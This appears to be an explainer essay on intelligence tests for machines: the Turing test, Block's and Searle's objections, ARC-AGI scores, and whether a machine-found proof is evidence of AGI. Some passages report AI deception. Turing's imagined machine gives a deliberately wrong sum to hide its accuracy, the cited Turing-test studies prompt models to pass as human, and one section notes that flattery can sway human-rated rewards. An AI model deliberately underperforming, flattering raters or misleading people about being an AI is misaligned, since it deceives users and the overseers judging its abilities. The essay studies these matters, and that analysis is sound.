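# Tests for telling machine intelligence from human intelligence, and whether a novel mathematical proof is evidence of AGI

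## What the tests are meant to detect

A test of machine intelligence is a way to infer what sort of thing a machine is from what it does. The best-known is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Later proposals include the psychological test batteries that clinicians give people, video games that the machine's makers have never seen, and making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Another proposal is that a machine's production of a new, correct mathematical proof is strong evidence that it has general intelligence, or even intelligence like a person's. The proof must be one that nobody had written before, so that the machine cannot have copied it from the text it learned from.

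In November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim connected with the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. People disagree widely about what such abilities show. Two months earlier Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, had said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", a remark that Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, treats as marketing. (AGI is short for artificial general intelligence.) Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, reports that within a week of the Riemann news a fellow researcher told him that AI is incapable of genuine creativity, which is why no AI has ever come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts, and perhaps it is, but someone can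 switch from proofs to questions in good faith if they only ever treated proof as a sign of some other property that was harder to observe.

### Three properties that tests run together

A test of machine intelligence might be meant to detect at least three different properties. One is behaving like a person. Another is generality, meaning competence across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. A third is human-like intelligence, meaning that the machine works by processes similar to a person's, however clever or limited it is. Everyday talk about intelligence rarely distinguishes these properties because they occur together in people, but a machine can have some without the others.

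ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, had some of the first property but neither of the other two. It played a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what the user typed and substituting fragments into its replies. Some users believed it understood them even after learning how it worked. The program could do nothing else, and nobody thinks human therapists work this way.

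For generality on its own, the first large language models are a fair example. They were barely articulate, as Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out, but one could put almost any kind of task to them. They also seem to have been organised differently from people. Brain damage can rob a person of speech and leave the ability to do mathematics or play chess intact, whereas Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning. (Today's models converse fluently, so they no longer make the point as neatly.)

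In the decades after Turing's paper, the builders of symbolic programs aimed for the third property, using explicit rules and logic to imitate the way people solve problems. The programs solved puzzles and played games but were largely useless against real-world complexity, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Whether or not the imitation was faithful, their builders aimed for a human-like process and got very little breadth.

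Level of performance is another dimension, independent of generality. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. This distinction matters for the proof criterion because a proof of a famous conjecture shows very high performance at one thing, but people usually want to draw conclusions from it about generality.

### What counts as AGI

The "general" in AGI refers to breadth. The term is commonly used loosely to mean a machine that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Authors who try to define it more exactly disagree about which people and which tasks, so whether an actual system counts as AGI can depend on the definition.

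Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, set a comparatively low threshold for general intelligence. They look for breadth (abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those domains). According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, they argue that general intelligence does not require perfection, a body or a resemblance to human intelligence. They conclude that if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models do too. They place revolutionary scientific discoveries in a "superhuman" tier of evidence, which few humans reach, so by their standard a machine can have general intelligence without proving a great new theorem.

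*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a machine that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It assigns ten points to each of ten broad abilities drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human cognition behind most major intelligence tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 in 2025, with all ten points for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn new things and keep them. The mathematics tasks stop at calculus, so a machine with full marks in mathematics would gain no more points there by proving the Riemann hypothesis. The proof could count only indirectly, for instance as a sign of on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 scored seven points.

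OpenAI's Charter sets a much more demanding standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates that wording to 2018. To meet this standard, a machine must outperform professionals at most jobs while working largely unsupervised, and proving a theorem is only one piece of work in one small profession.

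So language models of roughly the same generation already count as AGI under Chen and colleagues' definition, score a little over half under Hendrycks and colleagues', and can't yet be judged under OpenAI's, which depends on evidence from the labour market. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises decision-makers to treat AGI as a family of related concepts with no single threshold, which seems right. A claim that a proof shows AGI is therefore incomplete unless the speaker says which definition they mean.

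None of these definitions requires a machine to work the way a human does. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, compares machines with a representative sample of adults on ten cognitive faculties, and explicitly considers what a system accomplishes, not how. Hendrycks and colleagues come closer to considering process, since they prefer tasks that isolate one ability, so that a machine cannot make up for a weakness with an unrelated strength.

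### How a language model acquires its abilities

What a proof shows about a machine also depends on how the machine learned to write it. Most of these systems are large language models, which developers build in two broad stages.

In the first stage, the model learns from a huge body of text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to lower the penalty, and repeats this across the whole body of text. The model picks up things like grammar and long division, without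 anyone writing rules for them, to the extent that they help it predict text.

The second stage usually includes reinforcement learning. The model produces whole attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more probable. Sometimes the reward comes from people's ratings, which are slow to collect and can be swayed by flattery. A *verifiable* reward is one that a program can compute, for example by comparing the answer to a sum with the known one, running tests on a piece of software, or running a proof checker on a proof written in a suitable language.

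With verifiable rewards, a developer can train a model on a mathematical statement without having a proof of it, because a checker can judge any attempt. The model can therefore learn to write proofs that were in no text and that no person supplied, and this kind of independence from the training data makes a new proof interesting as evidence of AGI. But mathematics is also one of the few fields where a machine can practise almost without limit against a checker that makes no mistakes, so exceptional performance there may reflect the practice more than any general intelligence.

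### Open problems and formal proofs

An open problem in mathematics is a precisely stated question that nobody has yet answered with a proof. Open problems make attractive test items because there is no answer key to leak, but examiners can still recognise a correct solution.

How well they recognise it depends on the form of the proof. Mathematicians publish proofs as arguments in ordinary language mixed with symbols. De Toffoli and Duede observe in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that these proofs are often incomplete and full of tacit assumptions. They rely on what the community already understands, and an expert reader fills the gaps. Language models are very good at writing text that looks like such an argument, so the reader of a machine's proof has to worry about gaps that cannot be filled.

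A formal proof removes that worry. Its author writes the statement, the definitions and every step of the argument in an exact language, the best known being Lean. A program called a proof checker then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by a permitted rule, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The checker could contain a bug, which is one reason to run more than one. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians ran several checkers on the Riemann proof, and that all the steps were valid.

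A checker shows only that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the conjecture they had in mind. The checker also cannot distinguish a deep argument from a tedious one, or a new idea from an old one.

### Two senses of "emergent"

Discussions of machine intelligence often turn on whether an ability is "emergent", and the word has two senses that point in nearly opposite directions.

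In the first sense, an emergent ability is a real ability that nobody programmed. Researchers often add that it appears suddenly as models grow. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The suddenness may be partly an artefact of how the answers are marked, an objection that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces to work by Schaeffer and others in 2023. If a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁴. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers rises from about 6% to about 81%, even if nothing changes abruptly inside the model.

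Models do sometimes gain an ability abruptly, however. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes experiments on simple tasks such as copying a string. Models acquired the ability suddenly, when they learned a particular attention pattern, a way of drawing on the relevant earlier tokens. When this happened in training varied with their random starting parameters. Transplanting the learned pattern into an earlier version of the model could make the ability appear there too. This is good evidence of a real internal change, though only for small tasks.

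In the second, looser sense, calling a machine's intelligence emergent means that the machine only appears intelligent to an observer, and there may be no intelligence behind the appearance. ELIZA is the standard example. A correct formal proof cannot be only an appearance in this sense, because its correctness does not depend on anyone's impression of it, but it remains uncertain how much intelligence lies behind the proof.

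Krakauer and colleagues would say that a machine might produce a novel proof with quite little intelligence. They separate emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which they take to be the use of compact internal concepts, often linked by analogy, to solve a broad range of problems with little effort. In their account, a calculator has capability without intelligence, while a gifted mathematician does "more with less" rather than working like a collection of calculators. They thought language models mostly did more with more. They wrote in 2025, before the run of famous proofs, but those proofs do not obviously affect the argument, since a machine might prove a great theorem inefficiently. The better reply is to deny that efficiency is part of intelligence, as Chen and colleagues do. In Johnson's summary, they treat efficiency as a possible product of general intelligence and not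 as part of its definition. Much of the dispute over machine-made proofs stems from this disagreement, which no further proof will settle.

### Necessary conditions, sufficient tests and evidence

The remaining distinction is between necessary conditions, sufficient conditions and evidence. For example, a new neighbour who speaks fluent French must understand *bonjour*, so understanding it is necessary for fluency. It isn't sufficient, because many tourists who aren't fluent understand it too. Getting through an hour of unrehearsed conversation with a Parisian is close to sufficient, because only a fluent speaker could do it. Owning French novels is neither necessary nor sufficient, because some fluent speakers own none and some owners aren't fluent. It is still evidence of fluency, because fluent speakers own French novels more often than other people do.

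Producing a novel proof is not necessary for general intelligence, since people have general intelligence and almost none of them have produced one. Whether it is sufficient depends on whether a narrow machine could do it. Chess gives reason for caution, because it was once treated as a proxy for thinking, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov but could do nothing else of note. Even if a proof is not sufficient, it can still be evidence of general intelligence. The strength of that evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the proof would be from a general machine than from a narrow one.

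At present, tests may provide only evidence of AGI, not proof. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) states that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", and some test-makers acknowledge the limits of their own tests. ARC Prize, for example, warns that even a near-perfect score on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark would not be proof of AGI. The benchmark requires a program to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

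The gap between those two scores makes it unclear what is being tested. Burnell and colleagues would assess the whole system, including its built-in tools, but they acknowledge that this makes the intelligence credited to a model depend on the tools around it. The same problem arises with proofs. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. An unreleased internal model had found the proof, and Astra had then formalised and verified it. The proof is therefore little evidence that Astra could have found it. Astra's scores on other tasks also do little to show that the unreleased model is general.

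## Passing for human in conversation

### Turing's imitation game

The imitation game, as *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) first describes it, has three human players. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

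Turing offered this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion". If the meaning of "think" depended on ordinary usage, an opinion poll could settle whether machines think, which he found absurd, so he replaced the definition with an experiment. The game also separates intellectual abilities from physical ones, since the interrogator can't see, touch or hear the players but can ask about almost anything. In Turing's sample questions, the interrogator requests a sonnet, a chess move and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The imaginary player declines to write the sonnet, finds a checkmate, and after thirty seconds gives the sum as 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing later explains that a machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic because its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

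Turing treated success in the game as good grounds for saying that a machine thinks, but not as a necessary condition. He conceded that a machine might think very differently from a person and so play badly. He called this objection "a very strong one", but it gives no reason to doubt a machine that plays well. He also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. People sometimes mistake this prediction for a pass mark.

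### Lovelace's objection

Turing answered nine objections, and Ada Lovelace's matters most for novel proofs. In a memoir on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed, she wrote that the machine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do only what people know how to order it to do. If that is true of all machines, anything that looks original in a machine's output came from its designers.

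Turing first answers that Lovelace was describing the evidence available to her, which could not show what every possible machine would lack. The Analytical Engine was also universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital computer. So if any digital computer can originate something, a suitably programmed Analytical Engine could have too.

Turing then applies the same standard to people. He says nobody can be certain that their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching, or result from following well-known general principles. This shows that originality is hard to establish in anyone, though it doesn't show that machines have it.

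Turing thought a better form of the objection was that a machine can never take us by surprise, and he replied that machines surprised him all the time. As he admitted, a critic can attribute this to the person who is surprised, and his own example doesn't help, since he was surprised because he had calculated carelessly. But he also identified an error behind the objection, which he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to make. They assume that a mind that has a fact immediately has all its consequences too, and so see no virtue in "the mere working out of consequences from data and general principles". A mathematical proof is such a working out. The Riemann hypothesis followed from axioms mathematicians already accepted, yet nobody proved it until November 2026. A proof can therefore be original even though the axioms already implied its result.

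His last answer concerns learning. Instead of programming an adult mind, he proposed programming something like a child's and educating it, partly with signals that act as rewards and punishments. The teacher would often be "largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so it would be strange to say that the machine did only what someone knew how to order. Today's language models fit this description fairly well. But a modern Lovelace would point to the training data instead of the designers, and say that a model can only rearrange what people have already written. Against that version, Turing's remark about seeds planted by teaching is the only one of his answers that helps much, and it is a standoff. (The Lovelace test, a later proposal, is an attempt to turn the objection into an experiment.)

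### Language models in the imitation game

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, began with a simplified game in which each judge talked to a single partner for five minutes. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, real people 67% of the time, and ELIZA, the 1960s psychotherapist program, 22% of the time. This version is easier for a machine than Turing's because the judge has to compare the machine with an imagined person instead of a real one.

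Jones and Bergen's next experiment put a person and a machine side by side. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), they reported that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), includes a later experiment with longer conversations.

The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at once on a split screen, and after at most five minutes had to say which was the person. The 1,023 games that Jones and Bergen analysed had a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

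Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two prompts. In the basic prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and they included background such as recent news. In the persona prompt, they also told it to act as an introverted 19-year-old who knew internet culture and used slang. They chose this prompt because it had worked best of five in a preliminary study. In the table below, guessing would produce a figure of 50%.

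| Machine witness | Undergraduates chose it as the human | Prolific participants chose it as the human | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

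ELIZA served as a check, since judges who were guessing would have chosen it half the time. Its low score shows that they could detect at least some machines. Jones and Bergen then ran the game for fifteen minutes with 205 new Prolific participants, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Judges chose GPT-5 59% of the time, LLaMa 56%, and ELIZA 17%. Tripling the time did not expose GPT-5 or LLaMa, at least to untrained judges.

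These results easily meet Turing's forecast. Even with the basic prompt, judges correctly told GPT-4.5 from the human 64% of the time, below the 70% limit he predicted. But the forecast would make a very lenient pass mark, because ELIZA, a program that only matches patterns, nearly meets it too. The Prolific judges picked out the human against ELIZA 73% of the time.

The 73% also means that GPT-4.5 was, strictly speaking, distinguishable from a person, because a judge who reversed every verdict on it would have been right 73% of the time. Judges found it more convincing than the actual people. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each witness with their own idea of how humans and machines behave, and that GPT-4.5 fitted this idea of a human better than many humans did. They suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well if they too had been told to play an introverted teenager.

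Jones and Bergen defend the persona prompt on the grounds that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that a language model with none would simply say it was an AI. That seems fair if the claim is only that the models can pass. The prompt matters more if passing is supposed to be evidence of intelligence, because the researchers did some of the thinking by working out what sort of character the model should play to seem human. Bergen makes much the same point in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, where he accepts that the models can appear human-like but is less sure that they can figure out what it would take.

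### What the judges were judging

Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry. In Jones and Bergen's games, interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning only 12% of the time, and made small talk in 61% of the games. They mostly explained their verdicts by citing style, the flow of the conversation or personality. Some judged ELIZA human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect of an AI. A witness's ignorance of something was one of the more reliable reasons for judging it human, so a machine that displayed everything it knew would have been less likely to pass. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures humanlikeness more than intelligence.

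A judge can fail to spot a machine either because its text contains no clues or because the judge misses them. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to tell these two cases apart. They collected answers from people and GPT models to questions about short stories involving things like irony and deception, and kept only the correct answers. Each of 3,824 people then read one human answer and one machine answer to the same question and tried to identify either the human's or the AI's.

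A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typing errors and punctuation could separate the human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with about 93%. People did much worse, especially with GPT-5. When they looked for the human answer, their sensitivity was 1.10 against GPT-4 and only 0.27 against GPT-5, on a scale where zero means guessing. GPT-5 scored 2.01 when it acted as the judge.

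Part of the trouble was that judges still treated length as a sign of AI. GPT-4's answers tended to be longer than a person's, but GPT-5's were no longer unusually long. GPT-5's dense punctuation and lack of typing errors were now the better clues, and people who often used chatbots were better at noticing them when looking for the AI's answer.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the judges read single answers and could not ask follow-up questions, and nobody had told the models to imitate a person. So it can't show how much of GPT-4.5's success in conversation came from judges missing clues. Still, it is a good reason to think that a pass depends on the judges as well as the machine. The same machine might pass with one set of judges and fail with another, or pass this year and fail next year, without any change in its intelligence.

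### Intelligence and deception

Jones described the Turing test to UC San Diego as "a game about lying for the models". Markus Pantsar, a philosopher at RWTH Aachen, objects to the test for this reason. *Intelligence is not deception* (Pantsar, 2025) argues that a machine passes by making the interrogator believe something false about it. He sees no good reason to connect that ability with intelligence. A machine could pass with little ability beyond deception, and a very intelligent machine could fail because it was bad at pretending. When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman was reported to have passed in 2014, AI researchers mostly seemed to agree tacitly that it didn't matter much.

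Pantsar doesn't think Turing regarded deception as the main mark of intelligence. He also prefers Turing's original game to the modern one. He follows Susan Sterrett's reading of the original, in which the man and the machine both have to pass for a woman and so face the same task. In the version that Jones and Bergen ran, only the machine has to pretend.

His alternative is to introduce the machine into an existing community of people who regularly interact, without telling them about the test. The machine passes if, after enough interactions, they have not identified it as a computer. Its developers should have aimed for human-like intelligence, not impersonation. This test would probably be harder to pass with a few stylistic tricks. But it still involves some deception, since a machine that said it was a machine would presumably fail immediately.

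The objection doesn't apply to the proof criterion, because a machine doesn't have to pretend to be human to write a proof. Pantsar also thinks that experts in a field are the best judges of intelligence in that field. By that standard, mathematicians could credit a machine with mathematical intelligence, but they would have no special authority on whether it was generally intelligent.

### Block's table of conversations

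Better judges and more time would answer many of these complaints. But the philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that even a machine with a complete mastery of the test might have no intelligence at all. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, which he considers the strongest argument against the test, gives the reasoning in roughly these steps:

1. For every possible conversation of up to an hour, and every point in it, someone could in principle write down a sensible next reply. Block imagines that the replies are those of a fictional Aunt Bertha.
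2. A machine that stored all these replies, and looked up the right one each time, would pass any Turing test of up to an hour.
3. Such a machine would not be intelligent. It would only relay Aunt Bertha's intelligence, as a teleprinter relays the words of whoever is typing at the other end.
4. So a machine can pass the test, and even have a general capacity to pass it, without being intelligent.

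The computer scientists Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the same idea in 1956. It is the extreme case of a current worry about language models, that they do well on a test because they have memorised the answers.

The table would have to be extraordinarily large. Shieber assumes that English carries about five bits of information per word, so each extra word multiplies the number of plausible texts by about 2⁵, or 32. If the interrogator types *w* words, the table needs about 2⁵ʷ entries. For 20 words that is about 10³⁰ entries, and for 100 words about 10¹⁵⁰. In an hour of talk at 200 words a minute, with the interrogator doing half the talking, *w* is 6,000 and the number of entries has about 9,000 digits. Someone who had written a billion entries every second since the big bang would by now have enough for an interrogator who typed about 18 words. These figures are too low,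 because an interrogator can also type nonsense, which was one of the more effective strategies against Jones and Bergen's models.

Block knew that the table would grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, so he amended the definition of intelligence he was considering to require that a machine produce sensible replies without such growth. This condition concerns what happens inside the machine, and he held that a test of behaviour could not check it.

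### Shieber's reply

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues that passing a Turing test can be overwhelming statistical evidence that a machine is not a lookup table. He accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, and so that passing does not logically guarantee intelligence.

He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. An interactive proof is an exchange, unlike the proofs mathematicians publish. A verifier sets random challenges that a prover can reliably meet only by having the knowledge or ability in question. A bluffer with an even chance of surviving each challenge has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of surviving *k* independent challenges. The verifier never reaches certainty but can make the risk of error as small as she likes.

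Shieber first applies this to the inference from a sample of conversation to a general capacity. Suppose an interrogator picks *k* sequences of remarks at random from all possible ones, and the machine responds sensibly to at least three quarters of them. If the machine could handle fewer than half of all possible sequences, the probability of such a good result would be below *e*^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

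Shieber then argues that a table covering a fixed fraction of all possible conversations must grow exponentially with their length, while no machine can be bigger than the universe. He calculates a generous storage limit of 10²⁰⁰ bits from the age of the universe and the smallest volume in which physics would allow a bit to be stored. A table would exceed this limit for conversations of around 670 characters, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech. Even if the true limit were a thousand orders of magnitude higher, a table for 800-word conversations would exceed it.

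LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits each. By the same arithmetic, a table of that size would cover only about nine words from the interrogator. So when LLaMa passed for human in fifteen-minute conversations, it was not looking up each conversation in a complete table.

Shieber's reply therefore weakens Block's premise that a lookup table would pass, at least if the premise is about machines that someone could build. It doesn't challenge the premise that a lookup table would not be intelligent, which is very plausible. Block's conclusion still holds as a point of logic, but it is no longer much of a reason to doubt the intelligence of a real machine that has passed a long and searching test.

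This argument supports the Turing test less than it may appear to. Ruling out a complete table does not show that the machine is intelligent, because a compact program might also rely on shallow rules. ELIZA, for example, is tiny and has some sort of reply to anything. Shieber therefore needs the further premise that any machine with a general capacity for sensible conversation, and without exponential storage, is intelligent. He acknowledges that some other argument against the test might succeed. Krakauer and colleagues' complaint that language models do "more with more" would fit here, since a model can be vastly smaller than Block's table and still hold a conversation inefficiently.

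The statistics also depend on how the interrogator chooses the questions. Small talk about someone's day covers a small and predictable part of what a person might say, so the interrogator learns little about the rest. And someone who only reads the transcript can't rule out what computer scientists call a "cooked demo", in which the interrogator chooses questions that the machine is known to handle well. A famous proof is weaker evidence than a long series of random questions, because it is one success on a problem that nobody picked at random.

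### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle raised an objection that applies to any program, however compact. In his Chinese room argument of 1980, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for turning strings of Chinese characters into other strings. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person follows the rules and, without understanding a word, passes back answers that a native speaker might have given. Since a computer running a program also just follows rules for manipulating symbols, Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

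The systems reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the person is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the notes. The whole system may understand Chinese even if the person doesn't, much as a brain can understand English although no single neuron does. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and do all the work mentally, and would still not understand Chinese. A defender of the systems reply can say that the person would then be running a second system whose understanding they did not share. That idea is strange, but so is the idea of a person memorising rules for every possible conversation, and it isn't clear that intuitions about such a person are reliable.

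Turing had already answered a related argument from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said that a machine could not equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing thought that anyone who took this argument to its limit would have to doubt whether other people think, and that people avoid the problem by a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He also pointed out that examiners use a version of his game, the oral examination, to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks a sonnet writer why "a winter's day" would not do as well as "a summer's day".

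If Searle is right, a machine could produce even an original proof of the Riemann hypothesis by following rules, so the proof would not be evidence that the machine understood it. But his argument concerns understanding, which the usual definitions of AGI don't mention, so someone could accept it and still agree that a machine had reached AGI. On Turing's view, an examiner who doubted that a machine understood its proof could question it as they would a student, asking why a step was necessary or what would happen if an assumption were dropped.

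## Generality and human-likeness as separate targets

The imitation game measures how well a machine can imitate a person, and judges usually picked GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person. A test of generality has to measure the range of tasks a machine can handle instead. The best-known attempt to build such a test began with François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, who thought AI researchers were measuring the wrong thing.

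### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to treating skill as intelligence. A developer can make a program almost arbitrarily skilled at a fixed task by building in the solution or giving the program enough practice. Deep Blue relied heavily on its programmers' knowledge, so its victory over Kasparov is little evidence of how it would have handled a new game. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. By this definition, if two systems become equally good at something, the one that started with less relevant knowledge or needed less practice is more intelligent.

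He also gives a formula. Without its weights and averages, the contribution of a single task is:

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

*Priors* are the part of the solution the system had before it began the task. *Experience* is the relevant information it gained while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is the part of the solution that the simplest account of the practice examples does not cover. All three are fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task.

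Suppose two systems learn a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both take in 0.2 from experience. If the first began with priors of 0.1, it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. If engineers gave the second priors of 0.8, it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6. Both can now do the task, but the second relied mostly on what its engineers built in. Nobody can apply the formula directly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program, but it shows that a fair test has to control for both priors and experience.

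A claim of generality must also specify a range of tasks, since no system could be good at every conceivable one. Chollet uses the range that people can handle. He describes his test as measuring "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence". Psychologists use "fluid intelligence" to mean reasoning about new problems rather than using accumulated knowledge. "Human-like" refers to the tasks and the starting knowledge, so a machine could do well by a process quite unlike a person's.

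Other researchers think machine intelligence shouldn't be measured against people. In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues propose a test in which a machine has to find short descriptions of number sequences and predict how they continue. They base the scoring on the mathematics of compression so that it doesn't depend on which puzzles people find natural. But they don't necessarily expect people to do well on the test, so a bad score can't show that a machine lacks the generality people have.

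In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker grants that efficient learning shows intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. This doubt about the definition seems reasonable, because someone who learned slowly but ended up competent at almost everything would have general intelligence in the ordinary sense.

### A puzzle in words

Chollet's test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A single rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is a simple puzzle in that style.

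In the first pair of grids, a red bar starts to the left of a blue square, with three empty cells between them. In the second grid, the bar has moved three cells to the right and touches the square. The rule might be "move the red bar three cells to the right". In the next pair, the bar starts three empty cells above the square and moves down three. The direction varies, but the distance might still be fixed. In the last pair, the bar starts below the square with a gap of five cells and moves up five. The simplest rule that fits all the pairs is that the bar moves towards the square until they touch.

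In the test grid, the bar is to the right of the square, with a gap of two cells between them. The solver has to move the bar two cells to the left, a direction and distance that no example showed, and get every cell of the answer right.

To solve this, one must already be able to see a group of red cells as one object that can move and touch another. Chollet limits the puzzles to basic knowledge about objects, goals, counting and simple geometry, which he thinks people are born with or acquire very early in life. Knowing French or the rules of chess doesn't help. Because each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, practice on one should help little with the next. A developer could get around this by training a program on a million puzzles about sliding bars, so the test-makers keep some puzzles secret.

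### ARC-AGI scores in late 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation now runs three generations of the test. ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2 consist of grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games in which the player has to discover the controls, rules and goal by playing.

The leading models score close to the maximum on all three. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results* with the standard-set-up scores in Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

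| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | ARC-AGI-3, best set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, but an adapter can also preserve its hidden reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra, tested at six levels of reasoning effort, scored from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard set-up and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. Preserving the reasoning therefore mattered far more than the level of effort. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard set-up. But people keep their train of thought between moves, so the adapter seems to give a fairer comparison with them.

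For that comparison, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. Between them, they could solve every environment, though not everyone finished every level. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. ARC Prize originally used the second-best person, but *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that with such a tight baseline, one unlucky early choice could dominate a player's score. Using the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median is a fairly demanding baseline because it excludes people who gave up.

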